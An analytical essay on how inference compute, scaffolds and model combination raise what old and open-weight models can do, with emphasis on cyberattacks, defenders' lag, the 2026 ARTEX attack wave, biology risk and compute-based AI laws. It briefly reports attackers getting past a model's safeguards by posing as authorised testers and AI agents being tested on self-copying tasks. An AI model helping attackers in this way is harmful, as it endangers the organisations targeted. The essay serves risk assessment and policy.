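The simplest way to use more computation on a problem is to let the model write a longer chain of reasoning, in which each step can build on earlier ones or correct them. The s1 model gained almost seven points on AIME this way. However, a model that starts with the wrong approach may never abandon it. Goemans and colleagues note that long reasoning did little for earlier models and became much more useful once developers trained models for it with reinforcement learning.

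The user can also make the model start again from scratch. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. At least one therefore succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, 92% in 50 and 99.4% in 100. A weak model can therefore make up for low reliability with more attempts if it is cheap enough. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, about the same as a model that succeeds 10% of the time has in ten. The weaker model is then the cheaper choice if each of its attempts costs less than a tenth as much. At the prices in the British tests, an attempt with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about one seventieth as much as an attempt with Claude Opus. But more attempts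 do not help if a model has no chance at all of completing the task.

A success among the attempts is useful only if somebody can recognise it. Without any way to tell the answers apart, the user has to pick one at random and is back to a 5% chance. Suppose instead that a checker accepts every correct answer but also accepts a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is

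p / (p + f(1 − p)).

Suppose a model answers correctly 5% of the time, and a checker accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. Only 34% of the accepted answers are then correct. More attempts produce more accepted answers but don't change that share. A better checker, which accepts only 1% of wrong answers, raises it to 84%. With this better checker, a model that is right only 1% of the time gets a share of about 50%. A less reliable model therefore needs a more reliable checker to reach the same share.

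Repeated attempts probably strengthen old models more for hacking than for biological weapons, because the results are easier to check. Some tasks can be checked nearly perfectly. A program either passes its tests or doesn't, and an intruder usually finds out quickly whether they have got into a computer. In biology, checking one answer may take weeks of laboratory work and materials that are hard to get, so a hundred candidate answers may be little better than one. Even in hacking, a failed attempt can set off an alarm that makes the next one harder.

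Assuming that attempts are independent also overstates the gain from repeating them, because they all come from the same weights and may contain the same mistake. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each task in a set, ten attempts at each will solve about 65% of them. If it always solves a tenth of the tasks and never the others, its first-attempt success rate is still 10%, but ten attempts will solve no more than that. If it has a 20% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest, the first-attempt rate is again 10%, and ten attempts will solve about 45%. Putting a model's average success rate into the formula gives an upper limit, and the real result is lower whenever some tasks are harder for the model than others.

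When no checker exists, a user can sample the model many times and take the most common answer. This works well if the model's mistakes are spread across many different answers. But if the model is right 30% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, taking more samples makes that wrong answer more likely to win.

### One small model under five methods

Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, tested several of these methods on the same open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, whose four billion weights fit easily on a gaming graphics card. Their own method starts with 16 separate answers to a question. The model then gets four of these at random and writes an improved answer from them, and it does this 16 times to produce a new set. After ten rounds, or 160 answers in all,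 the program picks one from the last set at random. The method uses no outside checker, but the model can reuse any good steps in an answer that ends wrongly.

The scores below are percentages. HMMT is a mathematics competition like AIME, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and SuperGPQA tests specialist knowledge at graduate level.

| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
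| One answer | 43.9 | 27.2 | 49.6 | 41.9 |
| The model checks its own answers | 48.2 | 32.8 | 50.9 | 46.2 |
| The model revises one answer repeatedly | 53.3 | 39.2 | 51.4 | 43.5 |
| Most common answer | 68.3 | 35.0 | Not tested | 48.2 |
| Repeated combination of answers | 73.2 | 47.6 | 56.7 | 47.4 |

The comparison is fairly well controlled, since the weights never changed and the voting and self-checking methods had the same budget of 160 answers as the combination method. Repeated revision had only ten steps, so the table may understate how well it works. More computation helps a model work things out but does little to supply facts it never learned. Combining answers added 29 points on AIME and 20 on HMMT, but only seven in programming and less than six on SuperGPQA.

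With this method, the small Qwen model performed about as well as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini on its high setting. Goemans and colleagues use the result to show that inference can shrink the gap between leading and weaker models. However, the Qwen model dates from July 2025, about half a year after the other two, so this is a newer small model matching older, larger ones. R1 and o3-mini also answered only once, and they would probably have scored higher with the same method, because Venkatraman and colleagues found gains in every model family they tried, including models that already reasoned at length.

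Their result with a closed model is better evidence of what testers can miss. Gemini 3 Flash scored 37.8% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and 59.3% when they combined its answers. The combined answers beat Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think at about a tenth of the cost, even though they had no access to Gemini's weights and saw only summaries of its reasoning.

Self-correction seems to work less well in very small models. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested the two-billion-weight version of *Qwen3-VL*, Alibaba's family of models for answering questions about images. On all five sets of questions, the model did worse when it revised its answer than when it chose among several answers by vote.

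A model's training also affects how much a scaffold can improve it. Venkatraman and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B further training with standard reinforcement learning, and it then did worse than the original model on four of five tests when used with their scaffold for combining answers. When they trained it specifically to combine answers, it beat the original on four of five. Anyone who has the weights can train a model to fit a scaffold in this way, while customers of a closed service usually have to accept the model as it is.

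### Larger budgets in hacking tests

The study of hacking ability that found a doubling time of 5.7 months, by the small Australian nonprofit Lyptus Research, also tested the effect of a larger budget. Peters's report to the group's funders, *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, describes the study as an extension of a method from METR, another nonprofit that tests AI models. Ten security professionals helped establish how long the tasks take a skilled person. The researchers fitted a curve to each AI model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%.

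GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens per task. The Decoder reports that it had a horizon of 10.5 hours with ten million. That is 3.4 times as long, or about 1.8 doublings. At 5.7 months per doubling, the increase equals ten months of progress from new models.

The gain from a fivefold token budget is large, but the way the researchers measured it probably exaggerates the effect. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, they gave the larger budget only to tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had already failed. Those tasks got a second attempt as well as more tokens, and some of the successes might have come from the second attempt alone. The 10.5-hour horizon is also longer than any task the researchers tested, since the longest task in the sets the summary lists takes a person 6.8 hours.

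The British institute found a similar effect with its own tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and the testing company Irregular gave models from before and during November 2025 much larger budgets than usual, up to 50 million tokens or 1,000 turns. About 8% of the institute's tasks fell only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate followed the logarithm of the budget, which can be written as

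S(n) = a + b log₂ n,

where n is the number of tokens and b is the gain from each doubling. AISI gives the illustration of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points for each. Another 25 points at the same rate would take 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

An attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60. An attacker would care more about the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish anything, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. A test with a fixed, modest budget can therefore miss the budget at which a successful attack is cheapest.

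The older models in this experiment also gained from larger token budgets, but less than the newer ones. They often lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mainly led to more confusion. Both groups used similar scaffolds, which suggests that the ability to use a large budget depends mostly on the model. AISI adds that the results may not apply outside hacking, and that METR's work suggests they don't hold for all software engineering.

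The UK AI Security Institute used the same simulated networks to measure the effects of more computation and newer models, testing seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular skill from the operator. Using a newer model made a much bigger difference. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in an attack on a company network, while Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8.

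Even if GPT-4o had gained the full 59%, it would have reached only 2.7 steps with ten times as many tokens. If each further tenfold increase had added the same number of steps, a thousand times the original budget would have taken it to fewer than five. More tokens alone would not have brought the best model of 2024 close to the best model of 2026, at least on this kind of task.

The UK AI Security Institute can calculate a time horizon for the newest models, such as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, only with its usual cap of 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, the models succeed too often on its short tasks, the longest of which takes a person only 12 hours.

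### Combining 21 models

The definition of the high-water mark covered one model at a time, but a user can also combine several. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) estimated how much this could add. They ran 21 models ten times each on 16 sets of tasks and asked how well a user would do if they always knew which model to choose.

Different models fail on different questions, so choosing among them can greatly reduce errors. Using the best model for each question cut the error rate by an average of 54%, compared with the best single model for each question set. Choosing models this way could instead match the best single model's performance at 85% lower cost. Collecting ten answers from every model, with a perfect judge to pick a correct one whenever it existed, cut the error rate by 82%.

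These percentages make the improvement look bigger than it is. They are averages across the 16 sets, and on several sets the best model already scored above 90%, so a few extra correct answers removed most of the remaining errors. The average score rose from 82.4% to 88.8% with perfect choice of model, which is 36% fewer errors, and to 95.2% with the perfect judge, which is 73% fewer.

The judge is an even bigger problem. Fowler and colleagues openly assume that it never makes a mistake and costs nothing. This is nearly true for programs with good tests, but it makes the result meaningless for GPQA, where each question has four possible answers. The combination scored 100%, but 210 random guesses at each question would almost certainly score the same with a perfect judge to pick the right one.

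Fowler and colleagues account for luck more carefully. If 21 models each have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly and each tries it ten times, the luckiest will probably get about eight right. Choosing that model and reporting 80% would exaggerate its ability. After correcting for this, they found that earlier methods had overestimated quality by only about 1% but had a much larger error in cost.

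The study's most useful result for judging old models may be that combining models still left some tasks unsolved. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents carry out long tasks on a computer, the best single model succeeded 40.8% of the time at $2.61 per task. When every model made ten attempts, at least one attempt succeeded on 74.2% of tasks, at about $123 per task. The remaining quarter went unsolved after about 210 attempts each, and no judge could have helped with those because none of the attempts was correct.

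### Whether the model sets the limit

Experiments by Venkatraman and colleagues support the main objection to worrying about scaffolds and extra computation, which is that the underlying model limits what they can achieve. Over successive rounds, the average accuracy of the answers rose until it approached the share of questions for which at least one answer in the set was correct. A larger set raised that ceiling, but the method mostly found good answers that the model could already produce occasionally.

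In 2023, people built dozens of scaffolds around GPT-4, and one of them, AutoGPT, became the most popular new project on the software site GitHub. Researchers then tested four agents on tasks that a model might have to do to copy itself and keep running. The agents completed the easiest tasks, such as finding a password in a set of files, but none could create a Bitcoin wallet. Later models complete far harder tasks with simpler scaffolds.

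Many of the most impressive demonstrations also used leading models. Big Sleep ran on one of Google's best models. In the autumn of 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used an elaborate system built around Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that Claude automated 80–90% of the operation. Nobody has shown that the same system would have worked with a model two years older.

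Comparisons over time usually can't separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes experiments in which people spent up to eight hours on hacking puzzles with the help of chatbots from August 2025. Most of them, including people with some security background, couldn't solve the harder puzzles. Users with no expertise can now solve them all with agents such as Claude Code. But the models improved along with the software around them, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed.

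Goemans and colleagues concede that simple additions matter less as models become more capable, and that complex scaffolds may help strong models more than weak ones. But they argue that additions to weaker models still allow more people to do dangerous things, "even if the absolute ceiling remains at the frontier".

The reply is good because the objection concerns the frontier, while the danger from old models depends on the high-water mark. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack requires a score of 60. The best closed model scores 100 alone and 130 with a new scaffold, while an open-weight model scores 55 alone and 62 with the scaffold. The scaffold adds over four times as much to the closed model, but only the open-weight model's gain puts the attack within everybody's reach. The scaffold would make no practical difference to an older model that scores 20.

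Tools and computation therefore matter most for models that are already close to a dangerous level. GPT-4o is so far behind on simulated networks that a better scaffold for it is not a concern. But Kimi K3 already succeeds occasionally, so a modest gain in reliability could make success routine against a network as badly defended as the simulated one.

### How much ability remains unused

Someone deciding whether to publish a model's weights would want to know how much unused ability people will eventually draw out of it. AI safety researchers call this ability an elicitation overhang, and in 2025, after the release of GPT-5, they argued about whether it was large and whether it was growing.

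The more reassuring view was that the room for outsiders to improve a released model had stayed the same or shrunk since GPT-4. Developers now use reinforcement learning on a huge scale to bring out what their models can do, so less remains for outsiders to find. METR had put a lot of work into better scaffolds for its own tests, but the gains were small compared with those from waiting six months for the next models. On SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, Claude Opus 4 solved about 67% of the problems with only a command line and about 74% with a fuller setup. People who held this view guessed that enormous spending on inference could give a model the abilities of one released six to twelve months later, but that the cost would make this impractical.

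Their opponents pointed out that companies had built successful products such as Cursor and Claude Code because the software around a model makes a real difference. They thought an hour spent learning to write better prompts still greatly improved results. They also objected that testers who claim to have found the most a model can do are claiming to be better at drawing out its abilities than every engineer who will work on it over the next five or ten years.

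Both sides could agree that the amount of unused ability varies by task. When Anthropic let Claude run a small shop, it made many mistakes that the company blamed on poor tools and instructions. Developers earn a lot from programming and have trained their models hard for it, but have put much less effort into shopkeeping. The optimists suggested setting an upper limit by assuming that a model could do as well on neglected tasks as on those its developer trained it for. This is sensible for a rough estimate, but it assumes that the neglected tasks need no knowledge or skill that the training left out.

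A more speculative worry, for which nobody offered much evidence, was that the methods for bringing out abilities might work less and less well as systems become more advanced. Testers would then miss a growing share of what a model can do, perhaps without noticing any sudden failure.

Later results partly support the optimists' guess. The jump from 3.1 to 10.5 hours in the Lyptus study equals about ten months of progress, which is within the range they suggested. But they were wrong to expect cost to make such gains impractical, at least in hacking, where AISI paid an average of $10 for an attempt with a far larger limit. The fine-tuning that turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 also suggests that a leading open model can still have much more hacking ability than its developer has shown at release.

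Unused ability may matter most in biology, where outsiders know least about it. Even some people who thought models generally had little unused ability suspected that serious effort could make them much more helpful to someone building a biological weapon, because ordinary developers don't train for that. If so, open-weight models are more dangerous than they appear in tests. There is some evidence against this from OpenAI, which found no dramatic jump in ability in its worst-case test of gpt-oss.

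## Whether newer models protect people from older ones

If defenders always have better models than attackers, an old model should become less dangerous every year, even though nobody can withdraw it. A bank in 2028 could test its systems with a 2028 model. An attacker with a 2026 model would then find only the weaknesses that the much stronger model had missed, and there might be none. On this view, the high-water mark can keep rising without making anyone less safe, as long as the frontier stays well ahead and defenders are the ones using it.

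Mozilla, for example, used Anthropic's Mythos to find 271 security flaws in Firefox, and then fixed them. As Schneier points out in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, attackers can never use those flaws again, whatever model they have. He expects developers to make such searches a normal part of writing software. Models are also getting better at writing code, so new programs should contain fewer flaws to begin with. He thinks defenders with AI will eventually have the advantage over attackers with AI, but only after a more dangerous period.

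*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, applies similar reasoning to AI takeover. If developers learn to make closed models trustworthy while open-weight models remain dangerous, the closed models will have about six months to warn people and prepare. The balance between offence and defence should favour them afterwards too.

Defenders can also use open-weight models. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, argued in The Batch's *When guardrails go wrong* that an accidental attack on Hugging Face, which hosts downloadable models, had shown how open-weight models make defence easier. A small firm without access to Mythos can download GLM-5.3 and use it to look for ways into its own network before an attacker finds them.

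### How long a lead defenders need

All of this depends on how quickly defenders act. Let L be the lag, lately several months for hacking. Let d be the time defenders need to find the weaknesses that a new leading model can find, repair them and install the repairs. At time t, attackers with open-weight models can do roughly what the leading models could do at t − L, while defenders have dealt with everything the leading models could find at t − d. Since the frontier F never falls,

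F(t − d) ≥ F(t − L) whenever d ≤ L,

and the attackers find nothing they can use. If d is longer than L, they can use whatever the defenders have not yet reached.

d may be a few weeks for a browser that updates itself and years for a hospital scanner. If the scanner's maker has gone out of business, the fixes may never come. L also varies between attackers. Someone who tricks a leading closed model into ignoring its safeguards has almost no lag, so defenders' only head start is the time they had with the model before its release.

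A stronger model does not find quite everything a weaker one can, so the inequality may not always hold. Fowler and colleagues found, when they combined 21 models, that different models fail on different questions. An attacker who runs an old model thousands of times may find a flaw that a newer one missed.

Toner considers the argument in a footnote. Her examples are GPT-6-level defences against GPT-5-level hacks, and vaccines developed with Claude 5 against viruses engineered with Claude 4. She thinks this can work to some extent in some cases, but only as part of making good use of an adaptation buffer. People have to build and install most of the other defences she lists, with or without AI. She also warns that overhauling security at the companies that run critical infrastructure may be extremely difficult.

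### Finding, repairing and installing

As a made-up example, suppose a widely used program has 1,000 flaws that the best closed model can find, and open-weight models will be able to find the same flaws in six months. Defenders with early access find 900 of them, but the program's maintainers can repair only 100 a month, so they have repaired 600 when the open-weight models catch up. By then 80% of machines have installed the repairs, so the average machine still has 1,000 − 0.8 × 600 = 520 flaws that anyone with an open-weight model can find.

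| Case | Flaws found | Repaired in time | Machines with the repairs | Flaws left on an average machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 900 | 600 | 80% | 520 |
| Defenders find every flaw | 1,000 | 600 | 80% | 520 |
| More owners install the repairs | 900 | 600 | 95% | 430 |
| Maintainers repair 150 a month | 900 | 900 | 80% | 280 |
| The lag is nine months | 900 | 900 | 80% | 280 |
| Faster repair and more installation | 900 | 900 | 95% | 145 |

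In this example, a better model for finding flaws doesn't help, because the maintainers already have more reports than they can handle. Speeding up repairs by half helps as much as delaying the attackers by three months. A machine that never gets updates keeps all 1,000 flaws, however good the defenders' models are.

An attacker may need only one unrepaired flaw. If a system has had 20 exploitable flaws, and each has an independent 5% chance of still being open, the chance that at least one is open is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Reducing the 5% to 1% lowers that chance to 18%. But an intruder usually has to get past several barriers. If there are three, each with an independent 64% chance of having a hole, the chance that all three have one is only 26%. Defenders who can't repair everything can therefore still gain a lot by adding barriers.

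Publishing a repair can temporarily help attackers, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. GLM-5.3 produced its Firefox attacks this way. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, a study of attacks on already public flaws, chose Firefox partly because it is close to the best case for defenders, since it downloads updates automatically and needs only a restart to apply them. Even so, repairs for the flaws in the study took a median of 19 days to reach users after appearing in the code. Mozilla has since moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. Business software typically takes many weeks or months to update.

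The lag gives no protection against this kind of attack, because the attacker's model doesn't have to discover the flaw. A leading model might find a flaw that no open-weight model could have found. Once the maintainers publish the fix, an open-weight model may be able to work out the flaw from it and attack any machine that hasn't been updated. Giving defenders a better model can therefore make an older model more dangerous to people who don't install updates.

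In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) called on organisations to prepare for faster attacks. Uren (2026), in a Lawfare newsletter, took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought they could keep powerful hacking abilities out of malicious hands. After the release of a cheap model, GLM-5.3-flash, the programmer jyn wrote in *A year to fix security* that leading models could still find and fix flaws in the time left, but that deploying the fixes would be hard.

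Defenders could also try letting AI do the installing. Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained in September why they can't yet do this as freely as attackers can. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Chismon began with a maxim from the computer security researcher Halvar Flake, that attackers' problems are all technical and defenders' are all political. An attacker's program gets a clear signal when it succeeds, such as a message from a computer it has taken over, but a defender often has no comparable sign that a measure has worked.

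Mistakes also tend to hurt defenders more, because a bad repair can shut down the system it was supposed to protect, while an attacker may lose little from a failed attack. Chismon wrote that a company's directors may see little difference between such a shutdown and a real attack, except that they can't phone an attacker to complain. Somebody therefore has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it, which makes d longer no matter how good the model is.

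The problem is less serious for actions that people can easily reverse. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI wants organisations to cancel stolen passwords and isolate affected machines automatically, and let staff review the decision afterwards. Isolating one laptop by mistake disrupts one person's work for a few hours, while a faulty update to a payment system could stop a whole company from trading.

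Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, also judges that attackers have the advantage now and may keep it for some time. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, holds that neither side is bound to have the advantage, because it varies between tools and depends on what people choose to develop and deploy. Both could be right, since an early advantage for attackers could shrink as defenders automate more of their work.

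Even a general advantage for defence might not reach everyone. *The dual use gap* discusses who benefits from defensive AI and notes that small organisations, local governments and volunteer maintainers may lack the tools, expertise or people to respond. In the example, 80% of machines had the repairs, but many of the other 20% would belong to the same underfunded organisations year after year. Those organisations would stay exposed to old models long after the average machine was safe.

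### Flaws reported and flaws fixed in 2026

In April, Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. A well-prepared organisation can fix many flaws with such a model, as Mozilla did when it repaired 271.

But Mozilla has paid staff, a fast release process and years of practice at handling security reports, and much of the world's software is maintained without any of these. Finding more flaws doesn't protect systems that never get repaired, and Schneier notes that many systems can't receive repairs and many others could but don't.

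Software makers are also finding far more flaws than before. This is partly good news, because many of these flaws already existed and maintainers can't repair a flaw they don't know about. In early November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, noted that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had repaired more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

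A surge in known flaws can help attackers even if they exploit only a small share of them. Suppose, hypothetically, that attackers exploit 1% of recorded flaws. If recorded flaws double from 40,000 to 80,000 in a year and that share stays the same, the number exploited doubles from 400 to 800. Attackers still leave 79,200 unexploited, so a maintainer who can repair only a few flaws should start with those that attackers are most likely to exploit.

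### The attacks of autumn 2026

In late September, Martin reported that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates for months without a comparable rise in attacks. But by 24 November, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency mainly blamed freely available attack software, used with either cheap and capable open models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

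Three weeks earlier, British officials had said that exploitation had not risen in line with the discovery of new flaws. Both statements can be true if most of the new attacks did not rely on newly discovered flaws. The NCSC's report suggests this was the case. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses was new and that basic good practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. It gave the example of a forgotten key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which an AI agent can find in minutes.

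This weakens the idea that better models protect people by finding flaws first. A company could have installed every update that Mythos made possible and still left an administrator's password in a public file. A stronger model could have found the password too, but only if the company had used one to check.

Much of the concern was about ARTEX, an open-source tool for testing a network's defences. Its AI planner breaks a goal into steps, runs the necessary tools, reads the results and chooses what to do next. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports that attackers adopted ARTEX within weeks of its release in July. It was no longer available on the software site GitHub after 8 October, but copies kept spreading. Up to 24 November, 8,427 ARTEX control panels were counted on the internet, and 7,596 of them had first appeared after 8 October.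 Some of the panels belong to researchers and professional testers.

ARTEX is a scaffold, so it raised the high-water mark without anyone releasing new weights. Removing the original had as little effect as withdrawing a popular open-weight model would have. Microsoft said that a group aligned with the Chinese state had used ARTEX in attacks through ConnectWise, a software company. The group tried to sign in to cloud accounts at more than 2,250 organisations, and in several cases gained privileged access within three hours of first targeting an organisation. In another campaign, the China-based group Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malicious software at nine of them.

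On 5 December the FBI warned that such campaigns had been running worldwide since at least October, but it did not name victims or give the number of incidents. Earlier that week, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it had responded to "numerous" incidents, without separating attempts from successful break-ins. CISA found that attackers were using the same methods against the same weaknesses, but faster and against more organisations at once.

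None of this shows how much newer models add over older ones. ARTEX appeared in July and GLM-5.3 in the same summer, so the timing doesn't reveal whether a better scaffold or a better model made the difference. ARTEX also works with more than one model. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) identified both DeepSeek and another commercial model in the group's attacks. A model from 2025 might have found forgotten passwords almost as well, but nobody has published the comparison.

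The evidence doesn't separate open models from closed ones either. CrowdStrike also examined four hacking groups active between May and August. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which relays a report in WIRED, says the groups mostly used versions of Claude, along with some of DeepSeek's open-weight models. They often got past the safeguards by presenting the work as authorised security testing, so they didn't have to wait for open-weight models to catch up.

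Other causes are harder to rule out. Skinner notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) that officials blamed technical faults for most of the large outages at American agencies and Microsoft in the weeks before the FBI's warning. Investigators who have just learned to recognise ARTEX will also find more of it. Nobody can count the attacks that failed because somebody had repaired a flaw in time. Attacks rose while defenders had better models than ever, but there might have been many more without those models.

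### Lambert's reconsideration

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April. When he made this argument, GLM-5.3 had similar hacking ability and its weights had been public for over a month, but he saw little sign that much had changed. He thought a Mythos leak would have sped up existing trends, with more incidents but no sudden jump in risk.

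A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for what was coming, which he described as an expensive and difficult change forced on how the industry works with software. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability without calling it a disaster.

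His best argument was that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. In Epoch AI's Firefox test, GLM-5.3 built a web page that could steal files from a visitor's computer. A real attacker would still have to get people to visit the page in a vulnerable version of the browser.

CISA's finding that attacks had become faster without changing in kind supports Lambert's prediction of an acceleration. But his inference about April doesn't account for the software repairs that defenders with access to Mythos made in the roughly five months between Mythos and GLM-5.3. A quiet month after GLM-5.3's release therefore doesn't show that the same ability would have been harmless in April, before those repairs. *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, which Interconnects published that April, had itself called the delay before open models catch up "a total blessing".

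Lambert could fairly reply that the repairs can't have mattered much if maintainers had fixed only a small part of what Mythos could find, although they may have fixed the most dangerous flaws first. If the repairs did matter little, the world avoided disaster mainly because attackers are slow, few or content with easier methods. People can't rely on attackers staying that way as tools like ARTEX become easier to use.

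### Why biology is different

A software company can fix a flaw once and send the fix to millions of machines overnight, but nobody can do this for people. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* accepts that infrastructure defences may keep up with attacks, but describes human bodies as "a roughly fixed and very vulnerable attack surface". A model that can help someone produce a known pathogen will be just as useful for that in ten years if people are still susceptible to the pathogen.

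Even an existing countermeasure may offer little protection. Toner gives the example of smallpox. Doctors have had a vaccine for more than two centuries, but countries stopped routine vaccination after eradicating the disease, so most people alive today have never received it. In an outbreak, health workers would have to vaccinate large numbers of people while the virus was spreading.

A new vaccine takes longer. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020. People outside trials in Britain and the United States first received a Covid vaccine about eleven months later, which was exceptionally fast, and much of the world waited longer. Better models could speed up the design, but testing, manufacturing and giving the injections took nearly all of the time. Researchers have spent decades looking for vaccines against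 many other diseases. In the terms used for software, d is at least a year and often much longer, so a lead of several months is not enough.

People planning a biological attack also have to do slow physical work. They need materials, equipment and laboratory skills, and their experiments can fail. Defenders can make this work harder, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, and they can stockpile masks that work against many diseases. But they have to protect a whole population from an attacker who needs to succeed only once. Computer networks face so many attacks that defenders can learn from the unsuccessful ones, and the NCSC notes that current AI tools are easy to detect. With biological attacks, defenders might get no useful warning before the first one succeeds.

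Developers' tests suggest that in 2025 models were already close to helping novices create biological threats. Toner quotes OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats of this kind, and concludes that the adaptation buffer for that ability had begun. In OpenAI's worst-case test later that year, the altered gpt-oss came close to the same level. CAISI's tests suggest that GLM-5.2 is less likely than American models to refuse a novice's questions, but even a correct answer doesn't teach a novice to carry out an experiment.

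*Some thoughts on open-source AI* also warns against focusing on terrorists. Its example of a more central risk is North Korea becoming able to kill billions of people, which it can't do now. A state already has laboratories and trained staff, so a model's advice might help it more than it would help a novice.

### When an old model becomes harmless

An old model is harmless to a target as long as attacking that target requires more capability than people can get out of the model. Repairs to the target raise the requirement, but new techniques can raise what the model achieves. As an invented example, suppose a model scores 60 and an attack on a company requires 50. Repairs raise the requirement to 70, and the company is safe from that model. Two years later somebody publishes a scaffold that brings the old model to 75, and the company is vulnerable again unless it has kept improving its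 defences.

An up-to-date browser is probably the easiest case. Its maker can test every version with the best available model, send out fixes quickly and test again whenever models improve. An attacker with a model from 2026 should find very little to use in a well-maintained browser from 2030. The same attacker might do well against a factory controller that nobody has updated since 2026, because R has not changed.

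Weaknesses that people keep creating are a different problem, because companies will go on hiring staff, connecting services and leaving passwords in the wrong places. An old model that can find those passwords stays useful to attackers unless defenders keep looking for them, or arrange their systems so that one stolen password gives access to very little. For a disease without a vaccine, or one whose vaccine most people have never had, better models alone do not raise R. R rises only when people produce and use a countermeasure, or make it harder for attackers to get what they need.

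## What rules written for frontier models miss

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have laws for the most capable general-purpose AI models, and a draft bill in the US House of Representatives would add a federal one. Whether these laws cover a model depends mostly on how it compares with the leading models or how much computation was used to train it. A regulator can't tell from either measure whether people can still use the model to do harm several years later.

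### Lines that move and lines that stay put

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", who have to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as those models improve. Article 51 adds a test that is easier to check. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

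A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. The laws count the total number of operations used in training, not the number per second. At $2 per chip-hour, 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million, and ten thousand chips could do them in a month.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, which would cost about $140 million on the same assumptions, and applies its strictest rules only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. Maldonado writes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that Illinois and the House draft use the same definition. New York's law at first also covered distilled models, but in March 2026 the state replaced that provision with California's wording. Distillation is one of the main ways dangerous capabilities spread.

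Article 51(3) lets the European Commission change the EU's threshold without a new law, and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. California requires only a yearly reassessment. Regulators could have reason to raise or lower either threshold. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less computation, which is a reason to lower it. But cheaper hardware brings more models above the threshold, which is a reason to raise it if a regulator wants to monitor only the leading models.

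Developers can also rebut the EU's presumption by showing that their model is less capable than the most advanced ones. This argument gets stronger every year for any given model, even though the model becomes no less dangerous.

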